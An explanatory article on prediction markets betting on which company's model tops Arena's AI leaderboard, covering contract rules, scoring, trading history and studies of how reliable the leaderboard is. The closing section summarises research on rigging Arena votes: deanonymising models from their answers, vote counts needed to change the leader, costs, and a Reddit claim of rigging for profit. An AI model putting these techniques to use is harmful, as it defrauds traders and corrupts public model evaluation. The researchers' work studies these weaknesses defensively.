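# Polymarket's markets on which company has the best AI model

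## The contracts: what is bet on and how the winner is decided

Polymarket is a prediction market, a website where people trade shares that pay out according to real events. Since 2024 it has run markets on which company will have the best AI model at the end of a month or year. The winner is the company whose model ranks first on the text leaderboard of Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous AI models and vote for the one they prefer. (Arena was formerly called Chatbot Arena and LMArena, and many contract texts still use those names.) Only the leaderboard at noon US Eastern Time on the last day of the period counts.

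### Shares and prices

Each market is a set of yes-or-no questions, one per company. A Yes share on Google pays $1 if Google leads at the check time and nothing if it does not; a No share pays the reverse. Suppose a trader buys 100 Yes shares on Google at 40 cents each, spending $40. If Google wins, Polymarket redeems the shares for $100, a profit of $60 before any fees. If another company wins, the trader loses the $40. The trader can also sell early. If the price rises to 70 cents, the shares sell for $70, which the trader keeps whichever company wins.

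At 40 cents the purchase breaks even, on average, if Google wins four times in ten, so people read the price as an implied probability of 40%. This reading is rough, and in a market with few traders it can be worthless. Polymarket's *Best AI model on August 31?*, a market on individual models, opened on 14 August 2026 with its four outcomes at 49%, 48%, 26% and 26%, before anyone had traded. Exactly one of the four could win, so the probabilities should have added up to 100%, but they added up to 149%. DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026) points out that even in a busy market the last price may be stale, and a buyer has to pay what sellers are asking now.

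### From votes to ranks

On Arena a user types a prompt, reads two answers and votes, and only then learns which models wrote them. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names are visible do not count towards the ranking. To turn the votes into scores Arena uses a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, as *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the paper on the platform's method, explains. Every AI model gets a score R, and the chance that a voter prefers model A to model B depends only on the difference between their scores:

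P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Arena then finds the scores that make the votes it has collected most probable. The formula is the same one that underlies Elo ratings in chess, and until late 2023 the site used Elo itself, updating the scores after each vote. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), a post by the research group that started the site, describes the switch to fitting all the votes at once. This method suits language models better because a fixed version of a model should not change, whereas a chess player's strength changes over time.

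According to DeFi Rate, two Google models held the top places on 24 November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon with 1,539 points and Gemini 4 Argon with 1,528. With a gap of 11 points, the chance that a voter prefers Carbon to Argon is 1 / (1 + 10^(−11/400)), or about 0.516, which is roughly 52 comparisons out of 100. Two days earlier, Carbon led the small model Granite 4.1 8B by 222 points on Arena (2026), a gap that gives 78%. Voters can therefore prefer the top model to the runner-up only slightly more than half the time, and the contract pays the same $1 for a lead of one point as for a lead of a hundred.

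The scores also have error margins, since a different batch of voters would have produced slightly different numbers. LMArena's published ranking code computes 95% confidence intervals for them. Suppose a hypothetical model M scores 1,510 and model N scores 1,505, each with a margin of 6 points either way. M's interval runs from 1,504 to 1,516 and N's from 1,499 to 1,511. Because the intervals overlap, the votes are not enough to determine which model is stronger.

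Arena used to show this uncertainty in a column called "Rank (UB)", which gave each model a rank of one plus the number of models whose whole interval lay above its own. M and N would both have ranked first. Arena later replaced this column with a raw rank, which is the model's position by score and never produces ties, and a "rank spread", which shows the uncertainty. M now ranks first and N second, each with a spread of 1 to 2. The change probably dates from 14 November 2025, the date LMArena (2026) lists for a post on its ranking method. Polymarket ignores the spread, so M's owner wins outright.

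Arena's listing policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), requires a new model to be generally available to the public (with an exception for early releases on Arena itself) and to have at least 1,000 votes before it can enter the table. But companies may test unreleased models on the site under code names, and the votes from that private testing can give a model a score soon after launch. Arena marks such a score "preliminary" until enough new votes come in. None of the Polymarket rules described below excludes preliminary scores, so a model released in the last days of a month can still decide the market.

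Arena can also change its method while a market is running. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena began on 12 May 2026 to count votes from ordinary chats that it had converted into anonymous comparisons. It corrected for two biases in those votes, including one in favour of the answer on the left, and warned that scores might shift slightly over the following month as it added older votes of the same kind. Those shifts, like new models, could affect anyone holding shares in the markets for the end of May or June.

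### Style control

Voters tend to favor long answers with headings and bullet points, so part of a model's score reflects its style. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024) introduced style control to separate this effect from that of content. The method adds four variables to the Bradley-Terry fit: the differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headers, bold passages and list items. The fit estimates how much each difference sways voters. The adjusted scores estimate how the models would compare if their answers had the same length and formatting.

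Suppose model A gives accurate but terse answers, while model B gives weaker, longer ones with heavy formatting. If A's content is worth 10 points more than B's, and B's style is worth 25 points more than A's, then B leads by 15 points with style control off and A leads by 10 with it on. These figures are invented, but such reversals do occur. Arena reports that when the group first applied the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. In August 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 led with the control on and trailed with it off, which cost some traders money.

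Polymarket's main markets settle with style control off. Arena's leaderboard has it on by default, so a trader who doesn't change the setting sees the wrong scores. On 22 November 2026, the default table had Carbon at 1,527 and Argon at 1,520, a lead of 7 points. DeFi Rate reported a lead of 11 points two days later. The setting presumably accounts for most of the difference. Google was first with either setting that week.

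### How the rules changed

In the December 2024 market, people bet on families of models, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The family with the highest Arena score on 31 December would win, according to the text kept by Struct, a site that mirrors Polymarket's markets. The text also said that OpenAI's o1 "would count as a ChatGPT model", which could otherwise have been disputed because o1 does not have ChatGPT in its name.

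The January 2025 market, also on Struct, avoided the difficulty by moving to companies. Its outcomes were Google, OpenAI, xAI, Anthropic, Meta and any other company, and the owner of the top model would win, whatever the model was called. If two models tied on score, the company first in alphabetical order won. Neither of these early texts mentions style control. Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of August?* shows that by August 2025 Polymarket had specified the text leaderboard, the "Arena Score" column and style control off.

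Breaking ties alphabetically gives some shares a small advantage. In a tie, Anthropic beats Google, Google beats OpenAI, and xAI loses to nearly every other company. The rule also left unclear whether two models tied when the website displayed the same whole number for both, or only when their exact scores were equal.

Polymarket kept this arrangement into 2026. A February market, reproduced in Accrue's *Will Company E have the third-best AI model*, used score first and alphabetical order second, as did the market in Accrue's *Best AI model on April 17?*. A market for 1 May uses a new order, shown in a 29 April copy of Orrery's *Will any other model be the best AI model*. Its rules compare leaderboard rank first, then the Arena score if models share a rank, "including any underlying, unrounded, granular values", and use alphabetical order only if the scores are still equal. Polymarket therefore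 made the change no later than 29 April 2026, and probably during that month.

The mirrors show different rules for the June 2026 company market. Struct's *Which company has best AI model end of June?* had the rank-first text on 20 May, but Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of June?* still had the old text, score and then alphabetical order, on 4 June. Most likely, Polymarket opened the market under the old wording and later amended it, while Accrue kept the description it had first imported. Struct's *Which company has best AI model end of 2026?* also has the rank-first text, which supports this explanation. The evidence that the newer wording applies to the June market is strong but not conclusive, because neither mirror is Polymarket itself.

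Polymarket next amended its rules after Arena (2026) announced AutoEval on 30 July 2026. AutoEval gives a new model a score before enough people have voted on it. It uses a second AI system, trained by Arena on millions of past votes, to predict which answers people would prefer and vote in their place. In Arena's tests, AutoEval picked the better of two models more than 90% of the time when the true gap exceeded 10 points. That is good enough for a first impression, but the gap between first and second place is often smaller. Polymarket had excluded these scores by 14 August, when it opened a market whose rules do not count models marked "AutoEval", even if they display a rank. DeFi Rate gives the same exclusion for the company market of December 2026.

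### A worked tie

Suppose that at noon on the last day of the month, Google's best model scores 1,500.2 and xAI's scores 1,500.4. The site displays both as 1,500 and gives them the same rank.

If the 2025 rule refers to the displayed scores, the two companies are tied and Google wins on alphabetical order, despite its lower unrounded score. Under the 2026 rule, they are tied on rank, so the unrounded scores decide and xAI wins by 0.2 points. A trader with 100 xAI shares gets nothing under this reading of the 2025 rule and $100 under the 2026 rule. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a 0.2-point lead means that voters prefer xAI's model 50.03% of the time.

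Arena now gives every model its own rank instead of letting models share one. In that case, xAI would be first in the rank column and win at the first step. Checking rank first and unrounded score second picks the same winner as checking unrounded score alone, because the model with the highest score always has rank 1. This was also true when models could share a rank, since no model with a lower score can have its whole interval above the leader's. The real effect of Polymarket's April change is that the score's decimals now count before alphabetical order.

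### Outages and the confirmation of the result

If Arena's site is down at noon, the market stays open and settles on the first check after the leaderboard returns. A model that arrives during the outage could therefore win the market for its company after the month has formally ended. If the site never returns, Polymarket's older rules provide for "another resolution source" without naming one. Under the newer rules, the market resolves to "Other", so everyone holding Yes shares in a named company would lose.

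Polymarket uses the UMA Optimistic Oracle to confirm the winner. According to Polymarket, anyone may propose a result by posting a bond, typically $750. Others then have two hours to dispute it by posting an equal bond. If nobody does, the market resolves and the proposer gets the bond back with a reward. A dispute leads to a second proposal. If that is also disputed, there is a debate of 24 to 48 hours, and then holders of UMA's token vote, which takes about two more days. A proposer who is wrong or too early loses the bond.

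UMA's voters have little to judge in these markets, since the question is what a public table showed at a given minute. The published rules therefore give them no ground to set aside a ranking because somebody manipulated the votes on Arena. Polymarket can add "Additional context" when something unforeseen happens, but may not use it to change the basic intent of the question.

### Companion markets and Kalshi

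Polymarket has offered several variations of the main market that use the same leaderboard. Accrue's *Which company has second best AI model end of December?* resolves to the company whose model has the second-highest score. If the rule is read literally, one company could win both that market and the main one, as Google would have done with Carbon and Argon. Another variation settles with style control on, such as Accrue's *Which company has top AI model end of September?* from 2025, which Google won along with the main market.

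In a third type of market, traders bet on which companies will hold first place at any time before the end of the year. In the 2025 version, Accrue's *Which companies will have a #1 AI model this year?*, a tie for first was enough. Several companies can win such a market, so its prices can legitimately add up to more than 100%. A company's price is also a poor guide to its chances of being first on 31 December.

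Kalshi, a rival exchange, runs a contract that looks almost identical but can pay out quite differently. Under its *TOPMODEL* terms, each share is a bet on a single model, and Kalshi checks the ranking at 10 a.m. Eastern Time, two hours before Polymarket does. Models are ranked by Rank (UB), with ties broken by Arena score, then number of votes, then earlier release date. In the invented tie above, if Kalshi used the displayed scores, the model with more votes would win.

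Kalshi's contracts name single models, which matters more in practice than the tie-breaks. DeFi Rate reports that in October 2026 Google won on Polymarket, while all three models Kalshi had listed for the month lost. Someone who had bought Yes shares on all three would have lost their entire stake. Kalshi's listed models had also all lost in July and September, when Anthropic won on Polymarket. Kalshi does not list every model that might finish first, so adding up the prices of its Claude models does not give the odds for Anthropic.

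Opposite positions on the two exchanges also don't reliably offset each other. A trader might buy Carbon Yes on Kalshi and Google No on Polymarket for less than $1 in total, expecting one of them to pay out, but both lose if Argon finishes first.

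## The trading record: volumes, winners and price swings around releases

Google won the first six of the fifteen Polymarket markets that settled between August 2025 and October 2026, Anthropic won the next eight, and Google won the last. Their combined volume was about $202 million by DeFi Rate's figures, including $159 million in the seven markets from December 2025 to June 2026. The markets of 2024 and early 2025 were much smaller, with a few hundred thousand dollars traded on single outcomes.

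| Market settling at the end of | Winner | Volume ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | Google | 7.5 |
| September 2025 | Google | 2.9 |
| October 2025 | Google | 4.7 |
| November 2025 | Google | 7.5 |
| December 2025 | Google | 36.3 |
| January 2026 | Google | 29.0 |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | 22.5 |
| March 2026 | Anthropic | 16.2 |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | 21.1 |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | 11.9 |
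| June 2026 | Anthropic | 22.3 |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | 8.2 |
| August 2026 | Anthropic | 3.3 |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | 4.2 |
| October 2026 | Google | 4.2 |
| November 2026 (position on 24 November) | Google at 97.25%, Anthropic at 1.45% | 1.95, including Kalshi |

DeFi Rate counts all of a market's trading in the month it settled, which exaggerates the peak. The $36.3 million for December 2025 almost certainly belongs to a market that ran all year. PolymarketScan's *Which company has best AI model end of 2025?* lists nine outcomes with a combined volume of $31.1 million, recorded when Google's price had already reached 99.9%. Struct's *Will Mistral AI have the top AI model on December 31* shows a further $447,000 for another outcome, so a final total of $36.3 million is plausible. Polymarket also ran a separate market on first place at the end of that December, Accrue's *Which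 company has top AI model end of December?*, but it settled with style control on, and DeFi Rate follows the markets with it off.

Some of the other totals also cover long periods. Polymarket opened the March 2026 market on 2 December 2025 and, according to a copy of the June page, the June market on 10 October 2025. DeFi Rate's *Predictions on Best AI Model for April* (2026) describes a steady decline in monthly volume from December to March, but the December total covers a year of trading and the March total covers four months.

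### From Gemini's lead to Grok 3

On 3 January 2025, Polymarket's prices for the end of that month were 83% for Google's Gemini and 13% for ChatGPT, according to Mousterou (2025). Traders were far less sure about the end of the year, which left rivals more time to release something better. A few days later, the year-end prices were 36% for Google, 33% for OpenAI, 12% for xAI and 10% for Anthropic, according to a comment on *What organization will top the LLM leaderboards on LMArena* (2025).

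xAI released Grok 3 and OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Kubinec, in *Prediction markets*, follows the effect in Kalshi's year-end market, where ChatGPT had been the favorite when trading opened in November 2024. Grok climbed to 35% for two weeks in March, ahead of both ChatGPT and Gemini, then dropped behind Gemini even as xAI kept adding features. ChatGPT's odds drifted down over the year, so GPT-4.5 made no lasting difference.

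### GPT-5 and the misread leaderboard

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. According to DeFi Rate, OpenAI's price in Polymarket's August market reached 73% in the middle of the month, but Google then recovered and won. Accrue's *Will OpenAi have the top AI model on August 31?* lists one trader who held about 1,342 OpenAI Yes shares at 52 cents each and lost roughly $700.

According to *Gamblers now bet on AI models like racehorses* (Raab, 2025), Foster McCoy, a 27-year-old day trader, noticed in early August that people were misreading a ranking site that seemed to favor GPT-5. McCoy bet $4,500 on Gemini, waited a few hours for other bettors to change their minds, and sold for a profit of $10,000. If the whole profit came from this one purchase, the price more than tripled, and since a share is worth at most $1, McCoy must have paid 31 cents or less for each. Raab connects McCoy's trading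 with Kalshi rather than Polymarket, but both exchanges used Arena's leaderboard to settle their markets.

People most likely misread the style control setting. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, reported that GPT-5 had taken the top spot on the leaderboard across all categories. That was true of the default table, but the contract settled on the table with style control off, where Gemini 2.5 Pro was ahead.

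Even people who knew the rule argued about who was leading. *Google's Genie is more impressive than GPT5*, by theahura, originally took Google's high price as a sign that traders expected Gemini 3 in August. A reader replied on Hacker News that Google didn't need a new model, since Gemini 2.5 already ranked above GPT-5 on the table that decided the market. theahura objected that GPT-5 was ahead on that table, though the article now reflects the reader's view. Shared ranks may have added to the confusion. PYMNTS's *AI Model Betting Is the New Fantasy Football* (2025) quotes a Kalshi user who saw a tight race that month and could not understand why the prices were so far apart.

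By 28 August, prices in Polymarket's year-end market were 66% for Google, 16% for OpenAI and 14% for xAI, according to PYMNTS. Kalshi's prices were similar, with Gemini at 58%, ChatGPT at 19% and Grok at 17%.

### Gemini 3 and the Claude releases

Google released Gemini 3 Pro in mid-November 2025. The release did not change the winner on Polymarket, because the model it displaced, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was also Google's. It did change the winner of Kalshi's November market, where Gemini 2.5 Pro had led at around 50% early in the month but lost. Kubinec reports that in Kalshi's year-end market, which covered Gemini models generally, Gemini's odds jumped to over 91% shortly after the release.

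The first change of winner in the table followed Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026. The model was first on Arena by the next day. Traders had not expected this two months earlier. *Which company has the best AI model end of March?* (2025), a copy of the Polymarket page from when the March market had drawn only $253,521, shows Google at 79%, xAI at 10.3%, OpenAI at 5.5% and Anthropic at 3.6%. In late December, according to Kubinec, Google was at 74% for March and 65% for June, but Anthropic won both markets. Anyone who bought Anthropic at 3.6 cents and held until the March market resolved got back almost 28 times the stake.

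Anthropic's odds probably hardly moved in April 2026, even though it released Claude Opus 4.7 on the 16th. According to DeFi Rate, Anthropic started the month at 54%, with Google at 24%, and the new model pushed Anthropic up to 93.5% by mid-April. But the same page gives the same opening prices for March, and elsewhere has Anthropic at 95% for April before Opus 4.7 came out, so the 54% is probably left over from the March edition. Opus 4.7 did not win Kalshi's April market, which paid out on the "thinking" version of Opus 4.6, as it did in March, May and June.

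Google became the favorite again in October 2026. On 13 October, *AI模型競賽白熱化 谷歌十月稱霸預測市場* (吳, 2026) reported that traders gave Google a 70% chance and Anthropic, which had won the previous eight months, 23%. Meta had risen from about 1.5% to 3.5% after releasing its Muse Wonder models, and OpenAI was below 1%.

### What the volume shows

Trading volume is a poor measure of how many people are betting, or of how much they know about AI. This weakens the standard argument that heavy trading, $202 million in this case, is a reason to trust the prices. Asterisk's *Are Prediction Markets Good for Anything* (2026) bases that argument on the number of bettors, saying that theory and practice both indicate that markets with more bettors are more accurate.

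Of the $7.5 million traded in the November 2025 market, the largest share, $2.7 million, went to Mistral, a French company with almost no chance of winning, according to Accrue's *Which company has best AI model end of November?*. Google, which won, drew $833,000. The same happened in the year-end market for 2025, where Microsoft drew $8.7 million and Google $4.2 million, although Microsoft's price at the time was 0.1%. Traders also exchanged $4.1 million on Tencent, whose price stayed near a tenth of a cent throughout December, according to Polyguana's *Will Tencent have the top AI model on December 31?*. Accrue's *Will Google have the best AI model on October 31?* shows $1.1 million traded on Microsoft in the October 2025 market.

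The way volume is counted may explain part of this. If someone buys 1,000 Yes shares on Mistral at 0.1 cent each, they pay $1, and the trader on the other side pays $999 for 1,000 No shares. Valuing every share at its $1 payout, or adding the two payments, gives a volume of $1,000. If the whole $2.7 million had been traded at that price and counted in either way, the Yes buyers would have paid $2,700 in total.

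Why would anyone want the No shares? They can work like a savings account. A No share bought at 99.8 cents two weeks before the check time earns 0.2% if nothing surprising happens, or about 5% a year, and making real money this way takes large sums. The April 2026 market fits this pattern. It had drawn $11.8 million by 19 April, when Anthropic was already above 90%, and it finished at $21.1 million. So nearly half of the trading may have come after the result was close to settled. (I would not lean too hard on the first figure, one might say, since DeFi Rate's spring page gives both $10.4 million and $16.2 million for March.)

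A less innocent explanation is wash trading, in which people trade with themselves or with accounts they control, and so take no real risk. In *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading*, Yash Kanoria, Hongyao Ma, Rajiv Sethi and Allen Sirolly of Columbia University and Barnard College looked for it on Polymarket. They searched the platform's trades, which are on a public blockchain, for groups of wallets that traded often with each other and seldom with anyone else. They flagged 14% of 1.26 million wallets and estimated that wash trading made up a quarter of all trading over three years, according to Beyoud (2025) in *Polymarket volume inflated by ‘artificial’ activity, study finds*. The estimated share fell from about 60% in December 2024 to 5% in May 2025, then rose to 20% in early October 2025.

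The researchers suggest that users did this to look active in case Polymarket issued its own digital token, because crypto companies often give new tokens to their most frequent users. They don't accuse Polymarket of doing it itself. Polymarket's founder, Shayne Coplan, hinted at a token on 8 October 2025. Trading was also free at the time, and one person could open many wallets, which made it easy to trade with oneself. A hopeless outcome was convenient for this because its price barely moves and a mistake costs very little. The Mistral trades of November 2025 came just after Coplan's hint, so they may have had this motive.

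It remains a guess, because the study's published breakdown covers sports (45%) and elections (17%) but not AI. A later study, *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market* (2026), found much less wash trading with a narrower test. It counted only trades in which a wallet traded with itself or two wallets swapped sides within 128 blocks of the blockchain. Across 600 markets and 6.4 million trades, the median share was 0.97% and the highest was 22.2%. These figures are lower bounds, because the test can miss shares passed around three or more wallets, so they do not contradict the Columbia estimate.

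The number of traders, where it is available, is a better guide than the volume. Struct's *Which company has best AI model end of 2025* shows 12,396 traders on the Google outcome and $6 million in volume, which is more than PolymarketScan reports. Mistral, a hopeless outcome in the same market, had 531 traders and $447,000 in volume. That is an average of about $840 per trader on Mistral, compared with $480 on Google. The Google price still deserves some weight, even though much of the money elsewhere was noise, because more than 12,000 people traded on that outcome.

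### The prices against a simple rule

The previous month's winner won again in 12 of the 14 cases in the table, so someone who knew nothing about AI could have been right 86% of the time by always naming that company. The market prices are worth consulting only if they predict the winner better than this, and the obvious prices to check are those from before the two changes of leader.

Market prices did not help predict Anthropic's win in February 2026. The December prices for March and June had Google well ahead, as the rule did, and both were wrong. Prices from the last days of January would be a fairer test for February, but outsiders had little evidence to trade on because Anthropic's model took first place within a day of its release.

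Traders did better in October 2026. By the 13th they had Google at 70%, while the rule still pointed to Anthropic, but they also had two weeks of news that the rule doesn't use. All three models that Kalshi had listed for October lost, which suggests that the winning Google model was a recent arrival. If it was already first on Arena on 13 October, anyone could have picked Google by looking at the leaderboard. A fairer comparison would be with the rule that today's leader will still lead at the check time. That rule would have beaten the traders who paid 73 cents for OpenAI in August 2025, provided that its user checked the right table.

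A forecast's accuracy depends on the probabilities it gives as well as on which company it favors. A common score is the squared difference between the probability given to an outcome and the result, counted as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Anthropic opened March 2026 at 54% and won, which scores (1 − 0.54)², or 0.21. The simple rule, which puts 86% on the previous winner, scores 0.02. In October, when Google won, the market's 70% on Google scores 0.09, while the rule gives Google at most 14% and scores 0.73 or worse. Which forecast does better therefore depends heavily on the month. The rule also has a slight advantage in this comparison, because the 86% comes from the same months.

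The 2025 year-end market is no easier to judge. Google won, and its price rose from 36% in early January to 66% in late August and 99.9% just before the end. The winner's price must approach 100% eventually in any market that ends with the right answer, so the rise alone doesn't show that traders were steadily learning. Google's win doesn't make 36% a mistake either. Events with a 36% chance happen often, and a single result cannot show whether 36% was a better estimate in January than 60% would have been.

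Fifteen monthly results are too few to judge how accurate the prices are, and they amount to fewer than fifteen independent tests. By Kalshi's payouts, Gemini 2.5 Pro won three months in a row, Gemini 3 Pro won the next three, and versions of Claude Opus 4.6 won the five after that, so eleven of the results reflect just three models holding their lead. Testing whether outcomes priced at 80% happen 80% of the time, rather than 90%, would take about 110 independent markets, or about nine years at one a month. That estimate comes from a standard calculation with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

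## Experiments and audits: how reliable the leaderboard is

Polymarket's traders are forecasting Arena's ranking, so their prices are only as informative about AI as the ranking is. Someone could cast dishonest votes to distort the ranking and win a bet. Even if every vote is honest, the ranking could mislead, because the model voters like best may not be the most capable. Researchers have studied both problems, though they have tested vote rigging almost entirely in simulations.

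### How few votes can decide first place

*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) reports that removing two votes, or 0.003% of the total, from one set of Arena data was enough to change the leader. In both votes GPT-4-0125-preview had lost to a much weaker model, and without those losses it overtook GPT-4-1106-preview. Both models belong to OpenAI, so the change would have mattered for a bet on Kalshi but not for one on Polymarket.

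The researchers picked those two votes with hindsight, and an attacker cannot delete other people's votes, so adding votes is a more realistic test. *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation* (Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi, 2026) found that adding nine well-chosen votes to a set of 57,477 changed the leader. Under a stricter test, in which one model overtakes another only if its whole confidence interval lies above the other's, it took 13 times as many altered votes on average. Polymarket ignores the intervals, so the smaller numbers are the ones that matter to bettors.

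Close races in other fields can be just as fragile. According to The Decoder's *Popular LLM ranking platforms are statistically fragile, new study warns*, when the same method is applied to basketball, removing 17 of 109,892 games changes the top NBA team.

### Simulated vote rigging

Two papers at ICML 2025, a leading machine learning conference, estimated how many dishonest votes an attacker would need to manipulate the leaderboard. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (Huang, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) studied an attacker who works out which model wrote an answer from its wording, then votes for the favored model whenever it appears. In tests on 22 models, simple software identified most of them with more than 95% accuracy.

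The researchers then replayed about 1.7 million real votes offline and added dishonest ones. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro needed 696 extra votes to climb from second place to first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed 3,127 to climb from fifth to first. An attacker would have to ask many more questions than that, about 45,000 for Gemini and about 206,000 for Claude, because Arena chooses which models appear and most comparisons don't include the one being promoted.

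These figures assume that Arena has no defenses, but the site already blocked suspected bots, limited how much each user could do and looked for abnormal voting. After working with the researchers, it began adding logins and more CAPTCHA tests. Two of the paper's authors, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang, had also written Arena's own paper on its method. In a note in the paper, Arena said it knew of no attempt to manipulate the leaderboard, though an attempt could have gone unnoticed because a successful attacker would try to look like an ordinary voter.

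One proposed defense is for Arena to publish slightly altered scores, which would expose attackers who copy the public ranking to blend in. But Polymarket settles the bets using the published scores, so the alterations could decide who gets paid.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, made the attack more efficient. Arena calculates all the scores together, so a vote between two other models also slightly shifts the favored model's position. Their simulated attacker therefore voted in every comparison, not just the roughly 1% that included the favored model. Adding 20,000 dishonest votes to about 1.7 million past votes on 129 models raised a model by about ten places on average, compared with four for the simpler attack. Discarding improbable votes weakened the attack, but a model could still gain at least six places.

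However, the models in these tests ranked far from the top, and how hard it is to move a model ten places there is a poor guide to how hard it is to move one a single place at the top. Huang and colleagues found that low-ranked models needed only about 30% as many votes as high-ranked ones to move up a few places.

Honest votes can also distort the ranking. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) simulated people who ask only the kind of question that their favored model answers unusually well, for example in a particular language, and then vote for the better answer. In a set of about 100,000 Arena votes, this raised some models by 15 places. The researchers know of no protection against it. They expect the text leaderboard, which has more than 5 million votes, to be harder to move, because the effort needed in their experiments grew roughly in proportion to the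 number of votes. For ethical reasons, they did not try this on the live site.

### What an attack would cost and what it could win

Huang and colleagues estimate that an attack on an undefended site would cost $440, nearly all of it for software to recognize the favored model. Defenses can make it much more expensive. If Arena refused repeated questions, the attacker would have to prepare the software for each new question, at about $2.20 each. Lifting Gemini from second to first would take 45,000 questions, which would cost $99,000. The attacker might also have to buy many accounts. The $2.20 figure may be too high, though, because the software that Min and colleagues built also worked on questions it had not seen before.

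The number of votes needed in November 2026 was probably similar to the number in the simulation. According to DeFi Rate, Google had the top three models on the 24th, and the third, Gemini 4 Neon, had 1,523 points to Carbon's 1,539, so any other company was at least 16 points behind. A newly released model is much easier to push up than an established one because it has been in fewer comparisons. By the Bradley-Terry formula, a model that has won half of 20,000 comparisons needs about 965 extra wins to gain 16 points, while one with only 3,000 comparisons needs about 145. Both figures are somewhat higher for top models, which win more than half of their comparisons.

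Whether an attack is profitable depends on how much it raises the chance of winning and how many shares the attacker can buy. *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target*, by the bot-detection company Castle, gives the example of an attack that raises the chance from 20% to 70%. Someone who had bought shares at 20 cents would gain an average of 50 cents on each. Covering the $440 attack would take 880 shares, bought for $176, and covering the $99,000 attack would take 198,000 shares, bought for $39,600.

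The attacker may not find that many shares at 20 cents, because a large buyer soon has to pay higher prices. If the average price rose to 45 cents, the expected gain would fall to 25 cents a share, and the attacker would need 396,000 shares, costing about $178,000. The volume figures don't show whether anyone could buy that many. For comparison, Foster McCoy's successful bet in August 2025 was $4,500.

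An attack on an undefended leaderboard could pay off with a very small bet, but an expensive attack would make sense only in a busy market with a close race. Castle acknowledges that the cost of manipulating Arena today cannot be determined from the studies.

The fixed check time helps an attacker, because the attacker's votes have to escape detection only until then. Castle describes a similar case from June 2026, when Spotify removed more than 500,000 artificial streams of Malcolm Todd's song "Earrings". The removal dropped the song from first to fourth on the daily US chart, but Kalshi had already settled a market on whether Todd would reach number one. No public evidence links the streams to anyone who bet.

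### A claimed case on Reddit

In a Reddit post, apparently from early 2025, an anonymous user claimed to have rigged votes on Arena and made money on two prediction markets by doing so. The claim remains unverified, and two commenters gave different figures for the profit, $15,000 and $10,000.

The surviving comments are undated, so the post's date has to be inferred. One reader joked that the user had started a war for votes between OpenAI and Google, which fits January 2025, when Gemini and ChatGPT were the favorites on Polymarket. Arena said that same month that it knew of no manipulation, so the post probably came after that statement.

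Arena denied that the attack could have worked. According to commenters who quoted its reply, it said that a Python script would not be enough, that attackers might not notice when it filtered out their votes, and that it would release a test showing that such attacks fail. The post was gone by then or soon after, and one commenter said Arena had asked for its removal. The user had also speculated that companies such as Google were doing the same thing, but Logan Kilpatrick, a Google employee, replied that Google "100%" does not.

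Gwern Branwen, a writer on technology and statistics, found Arena's reply unconvincing. The user had given enough detail for Arena to identify the votes, yet Arena did not say it had found and blocked them. In Gwern's experience, organizations that respond to a reported hack by listing their defenses and demanding the report's removal have usually been hacked.

This is a fair reason for suspicion, but Arena may have wanted to keep its detection methods secret. The user's profit doesn't prove the claim either, because Google was already at 83% for the end of January 2025, and a bet on the favorite could easily have won without vote manipulation. To verify the claim, someone would have to match the user's trades with votes in Arena's logs and recalculate the ranking without those votes.

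### Private testing and *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Companies can also gain an advantage within Arena's rules. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million comparisons covering 243 models from 42 providers. It found that Meta had tested 27 unreleased models on Arena before it launched Llama 4, and that Google had tested ten between January and March 2025. The companies did not have to publish results for models they chose not to release.

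This lets a company benefit from luck. Suppose it tests three equally good models, and chance variation in the votes gives them 1,495, 1,500 and 1,508 points. If it releases only the third, the public score is probably too high. The more models a company tests, the higher the best score is likely to be, even if all the models are equally good.

Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model made by the AI company Cohere, to Arena. The copies scored 1,069 and 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 38 points apart, with nine models between them.

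Several of the authors worked at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena. They disclose this in the paper and say they began the study after noticing that Arena was showing one of their models less often than its rivals. The software developer Simon Willison called it "quite a salty" paper, but was not surprised that companies which could test dozens of models and pick the best would end up at the top.

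Arena disputes how much private testing helps. It says the two identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so the difference in their scores could be due to chance. It also objects to a simulation in the paper that shows large gains from testing many models, because the size of the gain depends on how much variation is assumed. The paper gives inconsistent figures for this gain, about 100 points for ten models in one passage and about 50 points for 20 models in another. Arena estimates that a company testing 50 models with 3,000 votes gains around 11 points, and that the advantage disappears as new votes come in.

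A rough calculation supports Arena's figure. With 3,000 votes, chance typically moves a model's score by about 6 points in either direction, and the luckiest of 50 identical models would score about 14 points too high. A 14-point error is much less than 100 points but more than Carbon's 11-point lead over Argon, so it could decide a bet. If a company releases a model shortly before the check time, too few new votes may arrive by then to correct its score.

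The two sides also disagree about whether Arena favors large companies. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of the site's data and OpenAI 20.4%, mostly because their models appeared so often. A single model from either company took part in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while the startup Reka never got above 3.3%. Arena says it shows the best models more often to give users a better experience, and that any company may test as many models as the site has room for. It had helped Cohere test nine since the start of 2025, two to three times as many as OpenAI or xAI.

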